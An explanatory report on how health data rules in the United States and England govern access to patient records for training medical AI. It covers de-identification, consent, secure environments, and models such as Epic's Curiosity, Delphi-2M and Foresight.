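# How national health data rules shape where medical AI is developed

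## What does medical AI need from health data, and who controls access?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from the records of past patients to help care for later ones. Some programs look for tumours on scans, while others estimate a person's chance of a stroke within three years or forecast how long a patient will stay in hospital. Nearly all of them learn from data that hospitals, family doctors, laboratories and insurers collected for another reason, usually to treat someone or bill for the treatment. Secondary use is the use of health data for any purpose other than the care of the patient they describe, and it includes training AI models.

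A health data regime is the set of laws, institutions and practices that decide who may make secondary use of a country's health data, for what, where, and what they may take away. The regimes of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the Nordic countries and China differ on all of these points. Whether these differences explain where medical AI gets built depends partly on what the data are and what a model can learn from them.

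### The kinds of data

Hospital records hold diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions, along with free-text notes in which clinicians explain their reasoning. General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who see most patients first in countries such as the United Kingdom, record more everyday and chronic illness. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. In its data, GP records and patients' own reports supplied mostly common conditions, while hospital records supplied the more aggressive ones, such as heart attacks and septicaemia. A model trained only on hospital data would therefore have records of most people only once they were seriously ill.

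A model can learn to recognise patterns in scans if each scan is labelled with what it shows. A model trained on labels from radiologists' reports learns to agree with radiologists, while one trained on labels from later biopsies or death certificates can in principle learn to detect what radiologists miss.

A register is a national database that records everyone with a given event, such as a hospital stay, a prescription or a cancer diagnosis. Registers are useful because they are complete. Denmark's register of hospital admissions goes back to 1977, and a personal identification number links it to the register of causes of death. But registers can lack detail about each person. The Danish data on which Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M did not include smoking, alcohol or body weight.

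A biobank is a store of biological samples and linked health information kept for research. The best known, UK Biobank, recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Biobanks are a main source of genomes, but genomes alone give little information about health. A model needs many genomes paired with medical histories to connect a variant with a disease. McKibbin and Shabani (2023), in *Genomic Data as a National Strategic Resource*, describe how this need has led genomic databases to include more and more routine health data.

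### Size, linkage, follow-up and variety

For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the expected number of cases in a dataset is the number of people divided by 10,000, and chance alone shifts the actual count by roughly the square root of the expected number. Developers also have to exclude some patients, often a fifth, from training so they can test the model on them.

| People in the dataset | Expected cases | Typical chance variation | Cases in a held-back fifth |
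|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | about 2 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 50 | about 7 | 10 |
| 50 million | 5,000 | about 71 | 1,000 |

Five cases are too few for a model to learn from. A cohort the size of UK Biobank would yield fifty, which might support a crude risk score. But if ten of those were set aside for testing, dividing them by sex and age band would leave only one or two in each group, too few to tell whether the score worked equally well for everyone. Checking that takes thousands of cases, which means using data from a national health system or a very large hospital network.

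The size of a dataset also limits how large a model is worth training. Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 people and found that models with around 2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performed best. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, used data from 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database run with hospitals that use record software from the US company Epic. Their largest Comet model has 1 billion parameters, and its predictions were still improving with scale on most tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Comet uses laboratory results, prescriptions and visits, while Delphi-2M uses mainly first diagnoses. Larger models also don't improve predictions on every task. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) kept the data fixed at 2.3 million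 patients and varied the model size. Disease prediction benefited from models with 32 million parameters or more, but medication prediction levelled off at 11 million.

Linkage means joining the records that different institutions hold about the same person. Cosmos merges each patient's records across 310 health systems but misses care received elsewhere. Such gaps are harmful because a model learns them too. Delphi-2M predicted rates of diseases found only in hospital records that were, on average, about ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Part of that difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute some of it to missing hospital data for some participants and periods.

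Follow-up is the time over which the records continue. UK Biobank invited people aged 40 to 69, young enough that few had yet developed a major disease, and then waited for cases to occur. Money can't shorten that wait, which is why old registers are so valuable. Delphi-2M's average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a person who gets the disease above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. Checking the ten-year figure takes a decade of records. UK Biobank has few records so far for people over 80, and Shmatko and colleagues do not regard the model as reliable beyond that age.

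Medical AI also needs data from varied people, but UK Biobank's volunteers are not typical of the population. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that 5.5% of some 9.2 million people invited took part, and that those who did smoked less, weighed less and lived in less deprived areas. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* reports that 9.3% of the eligible population reported poor health in the census, against 4.4% of participants. This skew can distort associations as well as estimates of how common a disease is. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* found that weighting the volunteers to resemble the population changed nearly all the associations examined, and a few changed sign. However, Delphi-2M lost little performance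 when Shmatko and colleagues tested it on 1.93 million Danes without retraining (an AUC of 0.67, against 0.69 in Britain). Denmark is a fairly gentle test because it is also a wealthy northern European country with universal health care.

### De-identification

The features that make health records useful to a model also make patients easier to identify. A long, linked history with dates, places and rare diagnoses may fit only one person in a country. The usual safeguard is to turn records into de-identified data by removing names and other direct identifiers. UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations and the free text of clinical notes. The data holder often keeps a coded key to link new records to old ones, and lawyers then call the data pseudonymised. Anonymised data, from which nobody can reasonably identify individuals, fall outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).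 *About this guidance*, from Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats identifiability as a spectrum and asks what a "motivated intruder" could achieve. The risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote" but need not be zero, according to *What ICO guidance on anonymization means for health orgs*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to pick out 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. That figure measures uniqueness, and an intruder must already know those attributes. Attacks are less effective when the link between the data and the person is weaker. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found a low success rate in matching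 genomes to photographs, even for an attacker who knew the person's actual physical traits. However, *AgentDoxx* (2026) stresses that data which look safe on release can become identifiable as outside information accumulates, and cites work in which an AI pipeline identified 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. After de-identified UK Biobank data appeared for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026, the committee that investigated for UK Biobank (2026) criticised "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in the whole literature on re-identification.

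Free text is even harder to de-identify. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports a comparison in which a neural model trained on one collection of clinical notes found 39% of the names in a different collection, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. Data holders who distrust such tools can withhold the notes, which leaves medical AI without the part of the record where doctors explain their reasoning.

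### Four controls on access

Apart from de-identification, which changes the data themselves, a country's health data rules govern the people who want to use the data. Four controls are enough to compare countries: whose permission a project needs, who may apply for access, where the computing happens, and what may be taken out of that place.

Asking each patient's permission for each study is the oldest model, and it is close to unworkable for a million records. Biobanks mostly rely on broad consent, in which participants agree once to a wide range of future research and an ethics committee usually reviews each new use. UK Biobank's participants agreed to the use of their records "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) describes broad consent as still the international default for biobanks, with dynamic consent,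 in which participants revise their choices online, largely at the pilot stage. European law is more restrictive. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that EU data protection authorities accept broad consent for defined areas of research, but not for every possible future purpose. *From concept to approval*, an account of a Belgian project to link genomes with population data, goes further and describes broad consent as already rejected as a legal ground.

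Legislators can also allow health data to be used without consent. Under an opt-out, researchers may use the data unless the person objects; under a legal mandate, the law itself authorises the use. Brückner, Dridi and colleagues (2025), in *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications*, give the German cancer registry as an example of a mandate. Doctors must report every case, and a patient's objection restricts only the processing of directly identifiable data. This makes the dataset representative, but individuals lose their say over whether they are included. An opt-out lets people leave and still keeps most of them in the dataset, but it assumes that they know about it. When a plan to pool English GP records became controversial in 2021, two million patients withdrew. In the United States, researchers may also de-identify existing records and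 use them without notifying patients.

Rules on who may apply for health data range from restrictive to nearly open. Only health systems that contribute data to Cosmos may use it, whereas UK Biobank has over 38,000 registered researchers, 84% of them outside Britain, according to *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank*.

Researchers may download health data to their own machines or analyse it in a secure environment, a controlled platform where they work without downloading individual records. The European Health Data Space, a new EU law, will make such environments the rule for secondary use. In federated learning, the model is sent to where the data are held. WIPO's *Health data governance and standards*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, describes the method used by the company Owkin, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data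 and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central server combines.

Rules on what may be taken out matter most where health data stay inside a secure environment. Many of these environments have an airlock, where people or software check every outgoing file. Staff know how to check a table of averages, for instance by refusing cells that describe only a handful of people. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to check because they can retain traces of the training data that no reader would spot. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that secure environments had no mature process for assessing them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) noted that keeping a model inside harms science because nobody elsewhere can reproduce its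 results.

### The Five Safes

Many data holders organise decisions about access with a framework known as the Five Safes, which grew out of work in 2003 to give researchers access to detailed records at Britain's Office for National Statistics. They consider whether the use of the data is appropriate and lawful (safe projects), whether the users can be trusted (safe people), how easily someone could be identified in the data (safe data), whether the facility prevents misuse (safe settings), and whether the results reveal anything about individuals (safe outputs). Several British health research bodies adopted the framework in 2020, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. For NHS records, the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) adds the question of whether a project serves the public interest.

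Under the Five Safes framework, strict control in one area can make up for looser control in another. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, rate common ways of sharing data by how much control the holder keeps. When registered users download files, the holder has little control over projects, settings and outputs, so it must control the data tightly by making the files less detailed. In a secure environment, control over the data is low and researchers see detailed records, because the holder has very high control over the setting and high control over people, projects and outputs.

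*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that the framework offers no specific security guarantee of the kind a cryptographer would expect, and that adding more "safes" only creates false confidence. This criticism is justified where one heading depends on another without saying so, as safe outputs depend on someone checking them. The framework also describes risk from the data holder's side. It covers patients' agreement only as part of whether a project is lawful, which is why permission needs its place among the four controls.

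### The test project and the three effects

Sending the same request through each regime allows a comparison on equal terms. In this request, a team wants to train a model on one million linked patient records and publish its weights. A million people would include about 100 with a disease that affects 1 in 10,000, enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Somebody has to handle identities at some stage to link the records, even if the team never sees them. Publishing the weights puts the most strain on the control over what may leave, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

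Synthetic data may offer a way around that last obstacle. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of Delphi-2M entirely on artificial patient histories generated by the first, and its average AUC of 0.74 was only about three points lower. However, training the first version still required real patient data.

Health data rules might affect medical AI in three ways. They might influence where teams build models and set up autonomous experimentation, in which AI chooses experiments, laboratory robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. They might change the pace of development, for instance by affecting how many months teams wait between applying for data and running their first analysis. And they might shape safety norms, such as whether developers test a model on patients from elsewhere before hospitals rely on it.

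Even if the countries with the loosest rules had the most medical AI companies, that would not show that the rules were the cause. The United States combines easy access to de-identified records with abundant capital, computing power and talent, and a large private hospital market, any of which might alone explain a concentration of companies there. The rules and the growth of the industry may also share a cause. McKibbin and Shabani show that China, the United States and the EU have begun to treat genomic data as a strategic resource, and a government that wants a biotechnology industry may restrict foreign access and subsidise domestic firms as parts of one policy. Development can affect the rules too, as when misuse of data leads to tighter ones. It can also be hard to say which country a model comes from. Researchers in Germany, Britain, Denmark and Switzerland built Delphi-2M, trained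 it on data from British volunteers and tested it on separate data from Danish registers.

With only five regimes to compare, better evidence has to come from within individual regimes. When a rule changed on a known date, researchers can compare development before and after, ideally against a country where nothing changed. Teams that requested similar data under two regimes can report how long each request took. If health data rules affect where medical AI is developed, they should shift work that depends on patient records but have little effect on work that needs hardly any, such as the design of new proteins.

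## How do US companies and researchers get health records?

The United States has no national patient record and no single authority that grants access to health data. Hospitals, clinics and insurers hold their own records, and a federal privacy law covers those records until the holders remove enough identifying detail. Medical AI developers therefore get records mostly through private agreements. Companies and hospital networks run the largest collections.

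### Whom HIPAA binds

The US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces its Privacy Rule, which applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers that bill electronically, as nearly all do. The rule also applies to their business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for them, such as suppliers of record software.

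The rule covers a diagnosis in a hospital's files but usually not the same diagnosis typed into a health app. Sherman (2026) points out in *The US AI health data collision* that many American companies are far freer than hospitals and insurers to train AI on the same data.

Hospitals may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking patients. They need each patient's written authorisation to use them for research, unless a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, or a similar privacy board waives it. They can also share a "limited data set", which drops names but keeps dates and ZIP codes, if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. Selling identifiable records generally requires the patient's authorisation.

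### Two routes to de-identified data

None of these conditions apply to de-identified data. Under "safe harbor", one of two de-identification methods in HHS guidance, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs and medical record numbers. Only the year may remain from any date tied to the patient, and everyone aged 90 or over goes into a single group. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

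If a record gives only years, an AI model can't learn whether a patient started a drug before or after a heart attack in the same year. Some data holders shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides the true dates but keeps the gaps between events.

Under "expert determination", someone with statistical expertise decides how much detail can stay in the data. The expert must determine and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient by combining the data with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for this risk and requires no particular qualification for the expert. An expert can approve exact dates for a recipient who works on a locked-down platform but not for a public release.

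Once the holder has de-identified the records by either method, the Privacy Rule no longer limits how they are used or shared. The holder can sell the data, and the buyer can train a model on them, without getting patients' consent or notifying them. HHS accepts that the remaining risk of identification is "not zero". No general federal law stops a buyer outside the health system from re-identifying people, so patients depend on contracts and state law for that protection.

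A business associate may also de-identify a hospital's records, but only if its contract with the hospital allows it. A software supplier with such contracts can turn its customers' records into its own dataset.

### The Common Rule and state laws

Research that federal agencies fund or conduct must also follow the Common Rule, which requires IRB review and informed consent. An IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm patients' rights and the research would be impracticable without it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes two large gaps in the rule's coverage of records. The rule covers records only if the researcher can readily work out whose they are, and even a whole genome sequence doesn't count as identifiable once the name is removed. Since 2019, the rule has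 also exempted secondary research on identifiable records that HIPAA already regulates.

The same revision let researchers ask for broad consent to future studies. Hospitals have little reason to seek this consent when they can remove identifiers from the records instead. A company that pays for its own research is outside the Common Rule, though separate rules apply if it tests a product that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

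States fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for a requested service, and a separate signed authorisation to sell them. But the act exempts data that meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification, so it restricts apps far more than it restricts the trade in hospital records. Illinois lets people sue over the disclosure of their genetic test results. California requires contracts that sell or license de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification, and Texas bans re-identification outright.

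### How the private collections grew

Hospitals have had to comply with the Privacy Rule since 2003, but for years most of them kept paper charts. In 2009 Congress began paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, and the program eventually cost more than $30 billion. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Most of the large collections of clinical data came after that growth began.

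Flatiron Health, founded in 2012, sells medical record software to cancer clinics. Its staff read doctors' notes to extract facts that billing codes leave out, such as how far a tumour has spread. The drug company Roche bought Flatiron in 2018 for $1.9 billion. Tempus, a Chicago company, sequences tumours for hospitals, collects the patients' clinical records, and licenses the de-identified data to drug makers. In April 2025, AstraZeneca and the biotechnology company Pathos agreed to pay Tempus $200 million for data and for work on a large cancer model. Truveta belongs to a group of about 30 hospital systems that pool their records and sell access to them.

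Epic, the largest supplier of record software to American hospitals, doesn't sell access to its patient database, Cosmos. Only health systems that contribute data can use it, and they elect the council that governs it. Epic's *About Cosmos* lists 304 million patients and 2,070 hospitals in the database. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, approved staff can quickly look up aggregate counts without IRB oversight, but analysts need certification from Epic to work on detailed data.

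A company that treats no patients can still buy access to health records from other organizations. *Medical Research with Meta Muse* (Ashoo, 2026) describes how physicians connected Meta's AI model to a third-party database of medical records and wrote ten research papers, each in under two weeks. Ashoo works for Meta, which funded the project, so this isn't an independent account of the papers' quality. But it shows how quickly a technology company can use AI on American patient records once it has a supplier.

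### The public collections

All of Us is a research programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that aims to recruit at least a million Americans. The Million Veteran Program combines genetic samples with the health records of veterans. MIMIC contains records from one Boston hospital, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepares them for researchers.

| Collection | People | Main funder | Who may use it | Individual consent |
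|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Cosmos | 304 million (2026) | Epic and member health systems | Approved staff of members | No |
| Truveta | over 120 million (2025) | Member hospitals, investors, customers | Members and paying customers | No |
| Tempus | over 7 million records (2024) | Investors and customers | Paying customers | No |
| Flatiron | several million with cancer | Roche and customers | Paying customers | No |
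| All of Us | about 633,000 with data available (2025) | NIH | Researchers whose institution signs an agreement | Yes |
| Million Veteran Program | over 1 million | Department of Veterans Affairs | Mainly the department's researchers | Yes |
| MIMIC-IV | about 365,000 | NIH grants | Anyone who completes training and signs an agreement | No |

All of Us depends on annual appropriations, and its budget fell from $541 million in 2023 to $357 million in 2024 and was cut again in 2025. Researchers must analyse its data on the programme's own cloud platform. MIMIC's users can download the files, which is why the dataset appears so often in academic work on medical AI even though it comes from a single hospital.

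### Epic's medical event models

Epic's Curiosity models, first called Comet, are the clearest example of what the private route can produce. Waxler and colleagues turned each patient's record into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a gap of three months, and trained the models to predict the next event. To estimate a patient's risk, a model generates dozens of possible futures from the patient's history so far. If 6 of 60 futures contain a stroke within three years, the estimated risk is 10%.

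Epic trained the first models on 115 billion events from 2012 to April 2025. The data covered only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, and left out clinical notes and images. Epic trained versions with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 78 tasks. For comparison, it also trained separate models for individual tasks, on up to 5 million patient histories each.

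The largest general model matched or beat the specialised ones on most tasks. For hospital readmission within 30 days, its AUC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. For patients with high cholesterol, the specialised models beat it on every diagnosis task. When predicting first diagnoses of six diseases, it had the best AUC for only one, but it scored best for all six on a measure better suited to rare outcomes.

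Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe the successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters. Its dataset covers 191 million patients, 49 million of them children, and adds blood pressure, weight and recorded deaths. The improvement was uneven:

| Task | 1-billion-parameter model | 4.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, adults (AUC) | 0.772 | 0.799 |
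| Average error in predicted length of stay, adults | 2.85 days | 2.77 days |
| First diagnosis of six diseases, adults (AUC) | baseline | between 1.7% lower and 1.9% higher |
| Laboratory values after a treatment change, adults (error) | baseline | 18% to 46% lower |
| Death within 30 days of hospital admission, adults (AUC) | not available | 0.942 |

The team changed the data, the model size and the training method together, so the results don't show which change helped. Part of the laboratory gain probably came from recording values in finer steps.

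Plenty of universities and start-ups could pay for the computing that Nagarathnam and colleagues used to train their model, but they can't get the records unless they belong to Cosmos. The training run took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Waxler and colleagues had estimated that the best use of computing power was about 1,000 training tokens, the small units into which events are divided, for each parameter. With a better training method, Nagarathnam and colleagues put the figure at about 75. At that ratio, one pass through the 289 billion tokens in their training set suits a model of about 4 billion parameters, close to the size they built.

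Since February 2026, researchers at member organisations have been able to use the models in a virtual lab that Epic provides. Epic plans to evaluate each clinical use separately before hospitals adopt it. All the published tests used Cosmos patients whose records the team had kept out of training. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that the models still need checks in local settings and in studies that follow patients forward in time. Researchers outside the member organisations can't run those checks, whereas the developers of Delphi-2M were able to test it on Danish registers.

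### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, HHS issued its first major revision of the Privacy Rule in years, nearly six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The changes mostly concern patients' access to their own records. Providers will have 15 calendar days to answer a request, down from 30, and must comply by July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The revision also sets rules for sending records to apps. This could give developers another source of training data, because HIPAA usually stops protecting a record once a patient sends it to an independent app. What the developer may do with the record then depends on the app's terms and on laws such as Washington's.

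Hospitals are also exchanging far more records through TEFCA, a federally backed national network. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the volume grew from about 10 million records in January 2025 to more than 1 billion by mid-2026. TEFCA is meant for purposes such as treatment, and companies that use it to gather data risk legal action. In March 2026 a federal court permanently barred GuardDog Telehealth from requesting records through the network, after the company allegedly obtained thousands by falsely claiming to treat the patients. Epic also sued over suspected harvesting of records, but dropped its claims against one firm, SelfRx, in June.

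Federal research policy is moving toward both wider access to health data and tighter controls on it. HHS is considering revising the Common Rule to exempt more research. NIH has proposed common requirements for deciding which research data to limit to approved users. In March 2025, it had already told researchers not to share generative AI models trained on the human genomic data it controls, because such models can leak their training data. NIH also announced a platform that year to link insurance claims, medical records and data from wearable devices, beginning with research on autism. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts bulk transfers of Americans' health data to China and five other countries.

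### Do the permissive rules deserve the credit?

Supporters of the American approach argue that de-identification lets medical research draw on everyone's care at little risk to anyone, and HHS gives much the same reason for allowing it. De-identified records can cover far more people than a program that enrolls participants. All of Us began enrolling people nationally in 2018 and had data available on about 633,000 by 2025, while Epic trained its latest model on records from 172 million people without asking their permission.

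Critics reply that patients have no say and little recourse. The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google years of patient records for research on prediction models. The hospital had removed names but kept dates of service and free-text notes. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued in 2019. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he could not show that anyone had identified him or was likely to. Under that reasoning, a patient cannot sue just because they object to the use itself. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to re-identify data that the law treats as anonymous, and asks whether the Common Rule should cover secondary research that develops AI.

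US law leaves patients out of the decision to share their de-identified records, as critics say. It also made very large datasets possible, as supporters say, but it did not produce them on its own. The rules on de-identification barely changed between 2003 and the arrival of Cosmos and Truveta more than fifteen years later. In between, the government funded electronic records, and one company came to supply software to a large share of hospitals. Companies that are allowed to share records also don't have to. Epic can lawfully keep outsiders out of Cosmos, and Truveta can lawfully sell access to its data, so a capable team without the right partner can still be shut out under the most permissive of the five regimes.

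### The test project

How a team gets one million linked records to train a model and publish its weights depends on its employer. A large hospital network may already hold that many patients' records. It can de-identify them and train on its own computers without consent and, in most cases, without a full ethics review. At Cosmos's average of about 1,685 tokens per patient, a million records would contain 1.7 billion tokens. At 75 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of roughly 22 million parameters.

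Patients receive care from different providers, and linking their records takes more work. Companies such as Datavant sell software that converts names and birth dates into coded tokens, so two organizations can match their records without sharing patients' identities. Someone must then confirm that the combined records still count as de-identified, since they reveal more than either set alone.

HIPAA has no specific rule on model weights. If the training data met the de-identification standard, the network can probably publish the weights. But an expert judges the risk for an anticipated recipient, and anyone in the world could obtain published weights. An expert who approved detailed records for use inside the network might refuse a public release of weights that could reproduce some of those records.

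A team at a Cosmos member could use records from far more than a million patients but would not be able to export the model's weights. UC Davis Health tells its researchers that they can export only aggregate files or images, not individual records, and only after Epic has reviewed them by hand. A start-up could license records from a company such as Truveta, but it would have to negotiate the right to publish weights with a supplier that makes its money by charging for access.

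The public collections don't solve the problem of getting health records. All of Us still has data available for fewer than a million people, and the Million Veteran Program mainly serves researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs. MIMIC has too few patients, and its curators ask anyone who shares a model trained on it to share it under the same access agreement as the data.

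## How are NHS records opened to AI research?

Developers can link a patient's records much more easily in England than in the United States, where unconnected hospitals hold them. Nearly everyone in England registers with a GP practice of the National Health Service (NHS), and one NHS number identifies a person at the practice and at every hospital. GPs have kept computerised records since the 1990s, and a national database of hospital stays goes back to 1989. But AI researchers have found these records hard to get, mainly because no single body can give permission for all of them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separate health services with their own data systems.

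### Who has to agree

Under UK data protection law, every set of personal records has a data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use them and answers for any misuse. Each hospital trust controls its own records, as does each of England's roughly 6,200 GP practices. Hospitals send a coded summary of every stay to NHS England, the body that runs the service, because their payment depends on it, so researchers can apply for hospital data in one place. Before the pandemic, GP practices had no general duty to submit their data in this way. A practice that agreed to share its records took on the legal risk itself, so refusing was safer.

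Controllers must also respect the duty of confidentiality, which English judges developed separately from data protection law. A doctor may pass on a patient's information if the patient agrees, if a statute requires it, or if there is an overriding public interest. Doctors can assume agreement when they share records for the patient's own care, but usually not for other purposes. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The ICO ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use.

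Research on a million people usually relies on section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets the authorities set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical research when asking everyone for consent is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. The Health Research Authority decides on each application, with advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Approval typically lets one trusted body see names and NHS numbers for long enough to link two sets of records. The researchers then receive only the de-identified linked records.

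Patients can object in two ways. The "type 1" opt-out, a form given to the GP practice, stops the practice from sharing a patient's records for anything except that patient's own care. The national data opt-out, which began in 2018, covers confidential information that any NHS body would otherwise release for research or planning, including under section 251. It does not cover data that the holder has already anonymised or disclosures that the law requires. Roughly one patient in twenty has registered a national opt-out, and many of them probably assume, wrongly, that it keeps their records out of all research.

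### Two failed collections of GP records

NHS England first tried to gather GP records nationally through care.data, a programme launched in 2013 to link them with hospital data. NHS England told households by leaflet in early 2014, but many people never noticed it. Doctors and campaigners objected that patients could not tell which companies might get the data, and opposition grew with the news that actuaries working for insurers had already obtained hospital records. NHS England paused the programme within weeks and closed it in 2016. By then about 1.2 million people had opted out.

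In May 2021 the health service announced a second plan, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and gave patients about six weeks to object before collection was due to begin. About two million people opted out. The government postponed collection, then abandoned the start date and promised that researchers would use the data only in a secure environment.

No court stopped either plan. Both collapsed because patients heard about them late and the GPs, whose cooperation they needed, would not defend them.

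### Secure environments and the Health Data Research Service

In 2020 the government used emergency powers to direct GP practices to send coded records to a national dataset, for Covid-19 purposes only. Two plans made outside the emergency had not produced such a collection. The Bennett Institute at Oxford also responded to the pandemic by building OpenSAFELY, a platform it developed with other researchers and the companies that supply GPs' software. Researchers write their code using made-up records, and the platform runs it on the real ones inside the suppliers' data centres. Researchers never see a patient's record, a public log shows the code they ran, and staff check the results before release.

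OpenSAFELY is the most private of the English routes, and NHS England has begun to open it to other research. NHS England wrote to GP practices about the expansion in May 2025, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. OpenSAFELY's design suits statistical studies better than large AI models, because developers usually need to look at the data when training goes wrong.

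NHS England also runs a national secure environment, and the NHS has set up a network of regional ones. In the *Secure Data Environment survey*, one regional team tells the public that universities, drug companies and charities may use the records after strict checks but cannot take them away. Regional environments can hold material that the national one lacks. Allen (2026), in *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects*, describes a surgical planning project that aims to link scans with patient records in the South West's environment so that software can analyse the images automatically.

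Secure data environments protect patients, but each has its own approvals and computers. Hetherington and Abubakar (2026) warn in *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK’s International Competitiveness* that structural problems in the present model put the UK at risk of losing leading AI researchers and partnerships with drug companies. Universities have an interest in this argument because they would like the data closer to their own computers. But the difficulty is real, since an environment built for statisticians may lack the graphics processors used to train large models.

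The government is opening NHS records to researchers through the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which should give them one place to apply for data. The government and the medical charity Wellcome announced the service in April 2025 with up to £600 million (Barrie, 2025, *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data*). In December 2026 it awarded £7.2 million to eleven projects that use NHS data (HDRS, 2026, *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*). That is a little over 1% of the announced funding, and it is too early to judge whether the service will shorten the wait for data.

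### Foresight

Foresight is the most ambitious attempt so far to train AI on English NHS records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it to predict the next coded event in a patient's history, as Epic's models do. *Foresight*, a set of project slides by Ellershaw (2025), lists 57 million people, about 8 billion events and 243 million parameters. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, lists 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The figures presumably differ because the team selected and counted the data differently at different stages.

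Training took four days on eight graphics processors, which would cost a few thousand dollars at most to rent. But NHS England's secure environment had no cluster of such processors, so Ellershaw and colleagues had to set up the first one, with support from Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks.

The data covered almost everyone, but in little depth. The slides' figures give about 140 events per person, compared with nearly 1,000 in the dataset for Epic's first models. Richard Dobson, who co-led the research, called the data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). He hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans later.

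Ellershaw planned to test the model on the direct and indirect effects of Covid-19. It would estimate each person's risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after an infection, and over all of 2023. The team would compare its accuracy with a simple statistical model's, and check whether it worked equally well across age, sex and ethnic groups.

The legal basis came from pandemic emergency rules, which had lifted the duty of confidentiality for research on Covid-19. NHS England had signed an agreement to share data for that research with a consortium convened by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), which is separate from HDRS. Patients did not have to consent, and NHS England did not apply the national opt-out. The GP dataset did exclude people who had lodged a type 1 opt-out with their practice, according to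 *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by medConfidential, which campaigns for patients' control over their records.

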